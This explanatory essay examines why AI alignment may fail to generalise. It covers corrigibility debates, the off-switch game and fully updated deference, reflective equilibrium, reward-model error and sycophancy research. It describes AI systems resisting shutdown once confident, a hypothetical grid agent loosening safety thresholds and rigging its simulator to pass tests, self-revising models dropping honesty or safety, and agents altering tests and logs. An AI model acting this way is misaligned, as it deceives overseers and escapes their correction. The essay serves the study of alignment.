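The forum post *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds an argument about simplicity. Neural network training tends to find simple solutions, which helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations. The post argues that this helps good values carry over much less, even when the system understands what its supervisors want. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that general intelligence works because of a fairly simple core, and that alignment has no equally simple core. A commenter on his essay disagreed, arguing that sound reflection on values may have a simple core, just as scientific inference has one in the rules of probability. Neither side has proved its view. The objection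 is strongest where people can safely try the unusual cases and judge the results, as with the reminders, and weakens as the trials become more dangerous or the results harder to judge.

Yudkowsky's main historical example is again natural selection, which favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception and fly to the Moon. He concluded from this that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far".

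The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly. It shaped the genome, which sets up how a person learns, and each person then acquired values from their own experience. An ancestor who wanted gazelle meat and a modern person who wants ice cream are two learners with different experiences, not one trained system that behaved well in one environment and badly in the next. Pope's objection greatly weakens the example as evidence about how a trained model will behave in new situations. It doesn't affect the point about missing feedback, which doesn't depend on the evolution example.

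### Why deference is a separate problem

Yudkowsky makes a different claim, easily confused with this one, about corrigibility, the willingness of a system to let people correct it or switch it off. He accepts that the environment doesn't favor, for example, valuing human welfare or valuing diamonds, so a capable system could have either objective. But he thinks almost any detailed way of thinking leads away from deference as it becomes more capable.

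Yudkowsky's analogy is a superintelligence that believes 51 is a prime number. Since 51 is 3 × 17, the belief conflicts with long division and with the fact that 51 chairs make three equal rows. He thinks such a mind could exist. It would keep the belief by refusing to learn anything that exposed the error, but could otherwise reason and improve itself. He doubts that training on examples people had labelled as if 51 were prime could produce it. *AGI Ruin* has a similar example, in which engineers try to train a system that understands arithmetic to answer 555 to 222 + 222. They might succeed on the training problems, but he expects the exception to fail on unfamiliar ones.

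Deference is supposed to be unnatural in the same way, because a system that has been switched off can't achieve its goals, whatever they are. MIRI researchers tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown.

Values are like the choice between 1 and −1 under the second update rule, where a small push at the start determines the result. Deference would be a third fixed point that very few starting points lead to. More data about what people want could get the values right without helping much with deference. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano thought training could find a simple core of deference that would hold up as systems became more capable.

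The arithmetic analogy probably overstates how hard it is to make a system want to remain correctable. The claim that 51 is prime contradicts other facts a competent system has learned, but wanting to remain correctable contradicts no fact. It conflicts only with other goals, and how badly depends on those goals. Yudkowsky could imagine a person of ordinary intelligence deferring to aliens with repellent values, but found this much harder to imagine if the person were far more intelligent and could rewrite their own mind.

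### Processes that judge themselves

A system might be able to improve its own values by finding and resolving inconsistencies in them. Stuart Armstrong points out in the 2015 forum post *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* that any such process stops when the morality it has reached approves of itself. People supply their moral intuitions at the beginning and hope that these will make the result good, but the test for stopping no longer refers to those intuitions, so a bad result can pass it as easily as a good one.

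Armstrong also expects mistakes to end the process too early. Suppose someone is trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. The task becomes much easier if they drop one of the two. Judging by the remaining value alone, they then see nothing wrong, so the lost one is unlikely to return. Even rare mistakes add up if nothing reverses them. If each of 1,000 rounds of reflection has a 0.1% chance of losing a given value for good, that value has a 37% chance of surviving. If the losses were independent, ten such values would all survive only about once in 22,000 attempts.

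Early mistakes can also matter more than late ones. In the second update rule, an error of −0.2 at the start turns 0.1 into −0.1 and sends the process to −1. The same error after eight steps turns 0.998 into 0.798, and the process recovers.

Armstrong suggests limiting how far the process may move from its starting point, or requiring the final values to be about as complex as human ones. The second safeguard could prevent improvements that make values simpler. A commenter gave the example of someone whose moral code has different rules for different races, and who would simplify it by giving everyone the same rules.

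Philosophers have long studied a human version of this process, which John Rawls named "reflective equilibrium" in 1971. A person compares their general principles with their judgements about particular cases, revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until they all fit together. Suppose someone believes that it is right to divert a runaway tram from five people towards one, that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop the tram, and that the right act is always the one that saves the most lives. These beliefs conflict, and the person could make them consistent by giving up either the judgement about the bridge or the principle. Two people who start with the same three beliefs could therefore reach different consistent views because they held those beliefs with different degrees of conviction.

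The result also depends on which judgements and theories are included. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a permissive view that admits any opinion as a starting point, while stricter versions admit only carefully considered judgements. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025), which applies the method to language models, discusses a version that also includes background theories about people and the world. Most of the support for these theories has to come from outside the moral views they help to test. Facts can therefore rule out some equilibria, but more than one may remain. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Baumberger and Brun quote, also allowed for more than one when he described the common task of philosophers as finding "what equilibria there are that can withstand examination".

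Researchers have simulated reflective equilibrium to find out how much agreement it produces. Baumgaertner and Lassiter, in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every individual is certain to reach an equilibrium. Even with many restrictions on deliberation, the community rarely settled on a small number of shared positions. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, found that a different formal model also failed to produce a unique result, but did increase agreement. These simulated agents are far simpler than people, so the amount of agreement they reach is weak evidence of how much people would agree. But the simulations show that requiring consistency can bring views closer without making them the same.

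*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) links a formal version of reflective equilibrium to greater accuracy and truthfulness in language models. That is encouraging for questions with a right answer to check against, but several different moral views could each be consistent.

### Reasons to expect agreement anyway

Human data may supply what the environment leaves out. Pope argues that training works best for goals that many people have already pursued in the data. The data contain plenty of people acting on human values, but essentially no examples of Yudkowsky's test task, duplicating a strawberry down to its cells without causing a disaster. Pope also expects the AI systems people build to be much more alike, and more like people, than the range of possible minds suggests, because they learn mostly from human text and in similar ways.

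Identifying the right objective could take little information. Picking out one of 1,000 equally likely objectives takes about 10 bits, or ten well-chosen yes-or-no comparisons with reliable answers. If a third of the answers were wrong at random, it would take at least 120 or so comparisons, which is still few. But a comparison provides no information if all the remaining objectives agree on it. A million questions about sending ten reminders or fewer would not separate objectives A and B. Pope's reply is therefore persuasive to the extent that human text covers the unusual situations a powerful system would create, or that training carries the right lesson over to them.

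In the MIRI exchange, Christiano expects that people will eventually reach good enough answers, which requires much less than a single correct morality. People could end up with several different positions, as long as all of them were acceptable, and they start with a great deal in common. The simulations of reflective equilibrium don't count against this, because they measured whether the agents agreed, not whether the positions they reached were acceptable. But Armstrong's worry applies here too, since a group that had drifted into a bad position might also consider its answers good enough.

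Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, and reasoning can discover these truths, then careful thinkers should agree on ethics for much the same reason they agree on arithmetic. Armstrong notes that a realist might welcome a process whose endpoint doesn't depend on the initial intuitions, but objects that such processes have many endpoints. Realism could be true without any particular process leading to the truth. A system could also discover what is right without being motivated to do it.

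### Predictions that make themselves true

Factual questions can have several stable answers too, if announcing a prediction changes the outcome. The usual example is a run on a bank, where customers withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. Suppose that when a trusted forecaster predicts that a share p of customers will withdraw, the share that actually does so is

3p² − 2p³

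A forecast of 55% leads 57.5% to withdraw, and a forecast of 45% leads 42.5% to do so. If the forecaster predicts the latest result each time, the sequence that starts at 55% ends at 100%, and the one that starts at 45% ends at 0%. Each final forecast is exactly right. The formula is the second update rule on a different scale, with v = 2p − 1, so the starts of 55% and 45% correspond to 0.1 and −0.1.

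Here the world does correct wrong predictions, and the process still has two stable answers. Whether a question can have several stable answers depends on whether its standard stays fixed when the answer changes. Most factual questions have a fixed standard. Forecasting an eclipse, for example, doesn't move the Moon. Some questions about values have one too. Careful researchers should all agree on what a particular group of people chose in a particular vote, because that is a matter of fact. But if an AI system influences what people want and then learns from their choices, its standard changes along with its behaviour, as in the bank run. Yudkowsky's contrast is therefore a good rule of thumb, with exceptions among both factual questions and questions about values.

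### Do models settle into different values?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares for supporting their case with vague theory and parables instead of evidence. The criticism is fair on this question. A direct test would train several models to equal skill on the same data, vary only their initial values, and let each one revise itself until it stopped changing. No published experiment seems to have done this, though several from 2025 and 2026 address parts of the question.

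The best-controlled of them concerns reward models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built from either Llama or Gemma, two families of language models. They had the reward models score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", relatively higher. In an earlier comparison, two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data put variations of "Freedom" and "Love" at the top.

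Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models, before any preference training. They also trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference was repeatable and surprisingly durable. The same feedback can therefore leave systems with different values if the systems differed beforehand. But the original models had learned from different text, and that outside information may explain the whole difference. The reward models also did not reflect on their values, and ranking words is very different from having an objective.

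Other studies show models becoming more alike. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two possible states of the world at a time, drawn from a set of 500. One test of consistency was how often a model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce such a circle 25% of the time, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1% of the time. Larger models also had more similar preferences, which the researchers suspect is due to shared training data. Consistency didn't make the preferences good, since some models valued AI systems above people.

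*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey participants. The advanced models formed a tight cluster outside the range of the human populations. Most models were further from their closest country than the two most different countries were from each other. *Value Portrait* (2025) also found that most of the 44 models it tested had similar priorities, tending to favour benevolence, security and self-direction over power, achievement and tradition.

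This agreement is weak evidence for a single stable answer, because developers use overlapping text and similar training methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute the cluster to current alignment practices. Models from different developers also still differ. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company usually set similar priorities when values conflicted, though not for every value.

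The values in these studies may not be stable. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that the values models express vary between uses, and *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that the values models appeal to can shift during a debate.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) comes closest to testing Armstrong's self-judging process. Six models released between 2024 and 2025 each started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each model rewrote its prompt, tried out the new version, and decided for itself whether to continue. In each of the 54 runs, the model was told to become better, to become happier, or to do whatever it liked.

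Whether a model stopped revising itself depended mainly on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in every run. GPT-4o did so in one run out of nine, and researchers extended another of its runs to 101 rounds. When told to become happier, Gemini-3 Pro cycled loosely through invented personas, returning to earlier ones every four or five rounds. A process of self-revision may therefore have no stable endpoint.

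Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model. Final prompts from the same model shared somewhat more value words than final prompts from different models (average overlap 0.59 versus 0.48). For the five models that Stroganov could still check, each model's final values were closer to the values it stated without self-revision than to those of any other model. This fits the idea that where a model starts influences where it ends up, but the effect is modest.

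In 22 of the 54 runs, a model dropped honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty from its prompt after including it earlier. One Claude Sonnet run ended with eight words that no longer mentioned helpfulness: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." This resembles the simplification that Armstrong feared, but GPT-4o and Gemini often added value words as well as removing them, so a loss need not be permanent.

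The models were also poor judges of their own progress. Stroganov had them compare answers written under successive prompts without knowing which was which. GPT-4o could not reliably tell the old answers from the new in any of 20 comparisons, although it had approved every change. GPT-5.1 preferred the answer from the earlier prompt eight times and the one from the later prompt three times. The experiment changed only the prompts, not the models' parameters. It measured the values that the prompts stated, and keeping the word "honesty" in a prompt through many revisions might not make a model any more or less honest.

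## Why does better factual accuracy not remove the failure?

Accurate knowledge of the world and of people is useful, as is an accurate reward model, but an AI system could have all three and still optimize for the wrong thing. It could predict what its actions will lead to and what people will do, say and approve of, and its reward model could agree with human judgements on nearly every new comparison.

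### A perfect picture of the world

Suppose an electricity company puts a coding agent in charge of its grid software and scores it on how few outages occur and whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and equipment shuts down to prevent damage. An agent that understands the grid could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes. With little understanding of the grid, the agent would probably never get a change accepted.

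*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives this example and proves a general result about agents that know their environment perfectly. In the paper's model, the true reward lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it. The designers fix a proxy reward, then the agent learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

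The paper calls performance catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold T, set somewhere between two cases. In the first, a robot's controller is a random, untrained network, so the robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot's reward is a random network, so the robot rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal, which is likely to be far worse.

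The main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to keep the agent above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [ T·log₂(T/B) + (1−T)·log₂((1−T)/(1−B)) ]

B is the average true reward from optimizing the best uninformative reward, plus half a standard deviation. For the outcome that is easiest to bring about, p is the probability that a fully informed agent could produce it, averaged over the possible environments. The expression in square brackets is a KL divergence, this time between two weighted coins.

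Suppose T is 0.5, B is 0.01 and p is one in a million. The bracket is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.505, or 2.82 − 0.49, which is 2.33. The proxy must therefore contain at least 2.33 million bits about what the designers want.

A simplified case shows where the factor of a million comes from. Sort all outcomes at random into a million groups, and suppose the environment allows only the outcomes in one group. The designers don't know which group, but the agent will find out and pick the outcome in it with the highest proxy reward. If 1% of outcomes are good, a random proxy will rank a good outcome highest in 1% of the groups. The designers need that to happen in half the groups, which takes 2.33 bits per group. Because the groups have no outcomes in common, the total is 2.33 million bits.

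This is less than 300 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph. But comparing two outcomes gives at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 2.33 million comparisons, or more than 28 million if a third of the answers were wrong at random. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be far higher. They suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. However, for the bracket alone to reach a terabyte with T at 0.5, B would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Attainability affects the requirement much more than B does. Dividing B by 100 raises it from 2.3 to 5.6 million bits, while dividing p by 100 raises it to 233 million.

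### How much the independence assumptions matter

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Learning that one blackout is bad would then give no information about a nearly identical one. Real reward models generalize, so Marklund and colleagues prove a second theorem for a simple kind of generalization. They divide the outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same true reward and different cells have independent rewards. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

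They argue that this barely helps in the coding example. If similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no more attainable than any one of its members, so the factor of a million remains.

The conclusion depends on similar outcomes being attainable together. Suppose instead that a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. At least one will be attainable 63% of the time, so p is 0.63 and the requirement falls from 2.33 million bits to 3.7. A single cell that is nearly always attainable, such as "the grid runs much as it did last year", would have the same effect. With a low bound, the theorem no longer rules out that a small amount of information is enough, but it doesn't prove that it is.

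The theorem also assumes that what is attainable is unrelated to what is good. People have spent a long time making good outcomes easier to reach, and their buildings, laws and habits contain a lot of information about what they want. An agent that learned from them could improve its objective as it learned about the world, but the theorem covers only objectives fixed beforehand. It is best read as a precise account of why knowledge of the environment doesn't help an agent with a fixed objective, and as weak evidence about how many bits a real system would need.

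A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call "Goldilocks' law", concerns agents under less pressure. The agent starts from a random choice among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. It then multiplies the probability of each policy by e^(λ × expected proxy reward), where λ is the optimization pressure, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the starting policies sometimes differ in true value, then for any information budget, however small, some proxy and some positive λ improve on the starting point. The theorem doesn't identify the proxy or the right pressure, and the improvement may be tiny.

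Marklund and colleagues interpret early stopping and KL penalties as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. This fits the result from Pan and colleagues' COVID-19 simulation, where more accurate observations tended to lower the true reward slightly.

### A perfect prediction of what people do

A system might get a better objective by watching people and working out what they want. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose it watches someone eat cake every evening. Each row of this table is a possible explanation:

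| How the person chooses | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Always takes the best option at that moment | To eat cake |
| Always takes the worst option at that moment | To avoid cake |
| Follows a fixed routine, whatever they want | Nothing in particular |
| Plans sensibly but gives in to temptation | To lose weight |

With suitable details, all four explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. To help the person, a system would need to know which explanation is right, because each calls for a very different kind of help.

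Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and simply produce the behaviour. More observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the system knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

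When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The explanations in the first three rows of the table add almost nothing to this minimum, so they are among the simplest possible. Simplicity can't even separate the correct reward from its exact opposite, because reversing both the correct planner and the correct reward takes only a few extra symbols and produces the same behaviour.

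They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because a full account of human bias contains many details. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short.

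People routinely work out what others want and often agree about it, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. A system would need such assumptions too, and could then learn the rest from data. One such assumption might be that people usually tell the truth when they calmly describe their goals. The assumptions might be few and easy to state, but observing behaviour can't show whether they are correct.

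Some ambiguity remains even if people never make mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses an assistant that watches a perfectly rational person take an action that is best for either of two goals. For instance, someone walking to the kitchen could want tea or coffee. If the assistant assigned equal probability to each beforehand, it will still do so after seeing the walk, because both goals require it. Unlike the problem with planners, this ambiguity goes away if the assistant waits to see which jar the person opens.

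### A perfect model of the raters

Reward models learn from judgements instead of everyday behaviour, but judgements contain mistakes too. A perfect model of these judgements would include those mistakes, as Yudkowsky noted in *AGI Ruin*.

Suppose one reward model scores answers purely on correctness and another adds a bonus for sounding confident. In 1,000 of the training comparisons, raters choose between a hesitant correct answer and a confident wrong one, and they pick the wrong one 60% of the time. The first model correctly predicts 400 of these choices, while the second, with a large enough bonus, predicts 600, so training will favour the second. Collecting a million more comparisons from the same raters would only strengthen the evidence for the bonus.

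Raters' random mistakes do much less harm than recurring ones, because they tend to cancel out as data accumulate. If raters make the same error whenever the same circumstances arise, training rewards the model for learning that error. The most serious case is an output that deceives the raters. Yudkowsky argues that a high rating then no longer shows that the output was good, so even a system that predicts ratings perfectly has learned the wrong target.

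### Learning what people want and then ceasing to defer

A system that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves this for a robot that is considering an action and wants to do what is best for a particular person. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

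Suppose a robot's action is worth either +10 or −10 to a person, who knows which, and switching the robot off is worth 0. If the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is good, acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for the person to decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person will allow the action only if it is good. A robot with this kind of uncertainty never gains by disabling its off switch, as long as the person always chooses correctly.

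If the person sometimes makes the wrong choice, the robot has to weigh their mistakes against its own. The last column shows how often the person can be wrong before the robot does better by acting without permission:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting now | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which deference stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 40% |
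| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example the robot defers only while the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. The better it knows what people want, or thinks it does, the less reason it has to defer to them. Sometimes it is right not to defer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also show that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful.

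*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that an uncertain robot may still do best to disable the switch if it can then find out what people want in some other way before deciding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this in their conclusion.

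Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI system that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The system concludes that blue paperclips were wrong and that the other two theories are equally likely, so by picking one it would expect to achieve only half of what was possible. If people could do better than that on their own, letting them switch it off looks better than guessing. But the system could also resist, ask people more questions, and then fill the universe with the item they want.

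The example is absurd because none of the system's theories includes what people actually want. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley and co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, objected to this. He argued that designers should give every possible human preference some initial probability, so that evidence can eventually favour the right one. If an error in the system's final estimate left people with 99.9% of the achievable value, they would still probably be much better off than without the system. Unless continuing to observe was guaranteed to be harmless, the system would have reason to ask permission for that too.

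Yudkowsky replied that a system stops deferring once it expects no further evidence to be worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain, and then acts on the average of its remaining theories. A capable system could foresee this and resist being switched off beforehand. He accepted that a rule for learning human preferences could be much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he thought any rule people currently know how to write would end up far from what they want. A system built with a perfect rule would be safe because its goals would be right, but it still wouldn't let people correct it.

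*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can stop accurate information from correcting a system's behavior. A system can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the code makes the system calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. It then prefers the risky action whether θ is 0 or 1, so learning θ from the person makes no difference. Giving the person a shutdown command doesn't help either, because the faulty system has no reason to obey it. In 5% of cases, the system is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50 points. These cases lower the average by 2.5 points, which is more than the other cases can add.

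If engineers instead program the system to obey every shutdown command, the person can guarantee an average of 0.9. The guarantee holds only if the system can't avoid situations in which it would receive the command.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that a system could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct, even if the designers follow Russell's advice. When two explanations predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour never changes their relative probabilities, so the designers' assumptions about human error remain in the final answer. Russell's point about a 0.1% error is sound, but it refers to the value people finally receive. A model of preferences can look 99.9% right and still omit something that a strong optimizer would sacrifice completely.

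Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that uncertainty can't replace a correct way of learning preferences. It is less persuasive as a case against uncertainty altogether, because a system with a lot left to learn, and no better source than the people supervising it, has a reason to defer to them.

### Why an accurate reward model can still train a bad policy

Engineers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as an average over a set of test answers. But an optimizer can find a mistake that hardly affects this average, as in the earlier example of a one-in-a-million fault.

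A low enough average error guarantees a good policy, but it may have to be extremely low. If the average error is ε and every possible answer has a probability of at least d in the test data, the answer the reward model scores highest can be worse than the truly best answer by at most ε/d. This is because a mistake of size m on an answer adds at least d × m to the average error, so the mistakes on any two answers can add up to at most ε/d. The reward model can score the worse of two answers higher only if its mistakes on them add up to at least the difference between their true rewards. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the rarest answer has a probability of one in a billion, guaranteeing that the chosen answer is less than 0.1 worse than the best requires an average error below one in ten billion. Long written answers are often far rarer than this, so the guarantee is of little practical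 use for language models.

Even a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can be a poor guide for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores barely separated the answers the policy was producing trained a worse policy than less accurate reward models did. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy according to differences in reward, so when the differences are tiny, the policy hardly changes. For the first couple of passes over the data, one inaccurate reward model even worked better than the ground-truth reward. The policy here learned too slowly, which is much less worrying than learning to exploit a mistake, but a test of ranking accuracy would detect neither problem.

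### Models that know the answer and agree anyway

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. It is a useful test case because experimenters can check whether the model can produce the right answer.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used multiple-choice questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly, including when the options were swapped. It then added a user's wrong opinion and counted how often this changed the answer. Ignorance can't easily explain these changes. All three models changed their answers more often when the user pressed the point over several rounds than when the user stated the opinion once.

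*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure "regressive sycophancy." How often this happens depends heavily on the test. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites one set of medical and mathematical questions on which users' disagreement led models from right to wrong answers in 14.7% of cases. In another study it cites, a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" produced agreement with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average across seven model families. The paper also cites evidence from models' internal activity that later layers override factual knowledge the network has already retrieved.

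The wording of the pressure also matters. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. In single exchanges, GPT-5.4-Mini adopted the user's wrong answer 18% to 79% of the time, depending on the kind of pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 14% to 60% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so 10% to 31% of the time. A single sycophancy rate therefore means little without a description of the test.

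Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how optimization can increase agreement without removing any knowledge. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(λ × reward) and rescales the results, which is the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If answers that agree with a false belief all score one point higher than answers that correct it, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^λ:

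| Agreement before training | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 83% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 96% |

Shapira and colleagues note that a model that starts out confident in its knowledge is nearly immune. The table shows that this holds under mild pressure, but under strong pressure even the model that originally agreed one time in a thousand almost always agrees. If the reward favours corrections instead, the same process makes the model more truthful. Under weak pressure, the kind of answer with the higher average score becomes more common, but under strong pressure a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can make agreement more common even if its average score is lower.

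Reward models often favour agreement with users. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five, and all endorsed users' wrong answers more than 24% of the time. The two worst did so 63% and 58% of the time. The researchers tried to remove the bias by editing the models' internal activity, but couldn't reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Users are often right, so a tendency to agree with them is partly useful.

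OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened in ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind the product. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the evening of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

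The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reactions.

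The trial couldn't independently check the new reward, because both measured what users liked. A more knowledgeable model would still have been rewarded for pleasing people, and might have been better at it. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company changed several things at once and didn't publish an experiment that separated their effects.

Newer models know far more than GPT-4o did, but they are still sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) asked 102 models from 17 companies for advice on decisions where a person was already leaning one way. The models included Claude Fable 5.1 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Every model gave more reasons for the person's choice than against it, and this tendency did not significantly increase or decrease in newer models. This is a broader measure of sycophancy than whether a model gives in on a factual question, since the person's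 choice may have been a good one.

Studies disagree about how model size affects sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite work in which larger models were more sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which training on human preferences increased sycophancy, while greater size and training in reasoning increased resistance to it. It also describes conflicting evidence about whether models are sycophantic before preference training. Human preferences are probably an important cause of sycophancy but may not be the only one.

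### When knowledge does help

A system that doesn't understand people can't reliably do what they want, even with good intentions. If it does, its designers might only need to direct it towards a concept it has already learned. Picking out one of a billion concepts takes about 30 bits, far fewer than the 2.33 million in the earlier calculation. Marklund and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only proxies that the designers fix without reference to the environment. An objective such as "what the people here want" depends on facts that the system can keep learning.

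Russell made a similar point to Yudkowsky. Someone who can't write down the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write a program that finds it, and computer scientists would rightly call that progress.

There is some evidence that current models already have useful knowledge of this kind. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in long conversations with users. Adding an instruction to prioritize accuracy reduced sycophancy in every model. The instruction gave the models no new facts about the topics, so they must already have been able to give better answers. But the users wanted kindness as well as accuracy, and the instruction mentioned only accuracy. It made seven of the eight models significantly more likely to respond coldly, and about half of these new failures were severe.

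More preference data can also help. Aouad and colleagues found that it raised the best performance optimization could achieve, though very slowly. If the comparisons come from people who understand the subject, a larger set reduces how wrong the reward model can be.

Better factual accuracy can remove the failure only if training directs the system towards what people want instead of what they will approve of. A knowledgeable system can represent both, and they agree in most cases. Suppose raters make a predictable mistake in 1% of 10,000 comparisons. Those 100 comparisons all favour approval, and the other 9,900 fit both objectives equally well. Designers would need comparisons in which the two objectives differ and the judge knows better than the ordinary rater, such as an expert's verdict on a persuasive but false answer. They would also need reasonable assumptions about when people are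 mistaken, which no amount of observation can supply.

The system's model of what people want must also remain accurate in the unusual situations that strong optimization creates. A model that has learned what people want from an electricity grid may predict poorly what they would want from a completely redesigned economy. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep updating its objective as it works by asking the designers about outcomes it is uncertain about. That would reduce how much the designers have to get right in advance, but only if the agent recognizes when it is uncertain and continues to accept their answers.

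## How does the problem appear in current language models and agents?

Sycophancy is one of the milder forms of reward hacking in current models. Wang and colleagues describe flattery and padding, as well as models that exploit an AI judge's biases or reach a right answer through invented reasoning, which checking only the final answer can't detect. Agents that write code and use tools can also alter the tests and logs that developers rely on, and most of the striking cases from 2025 and 2026 involve such agents.

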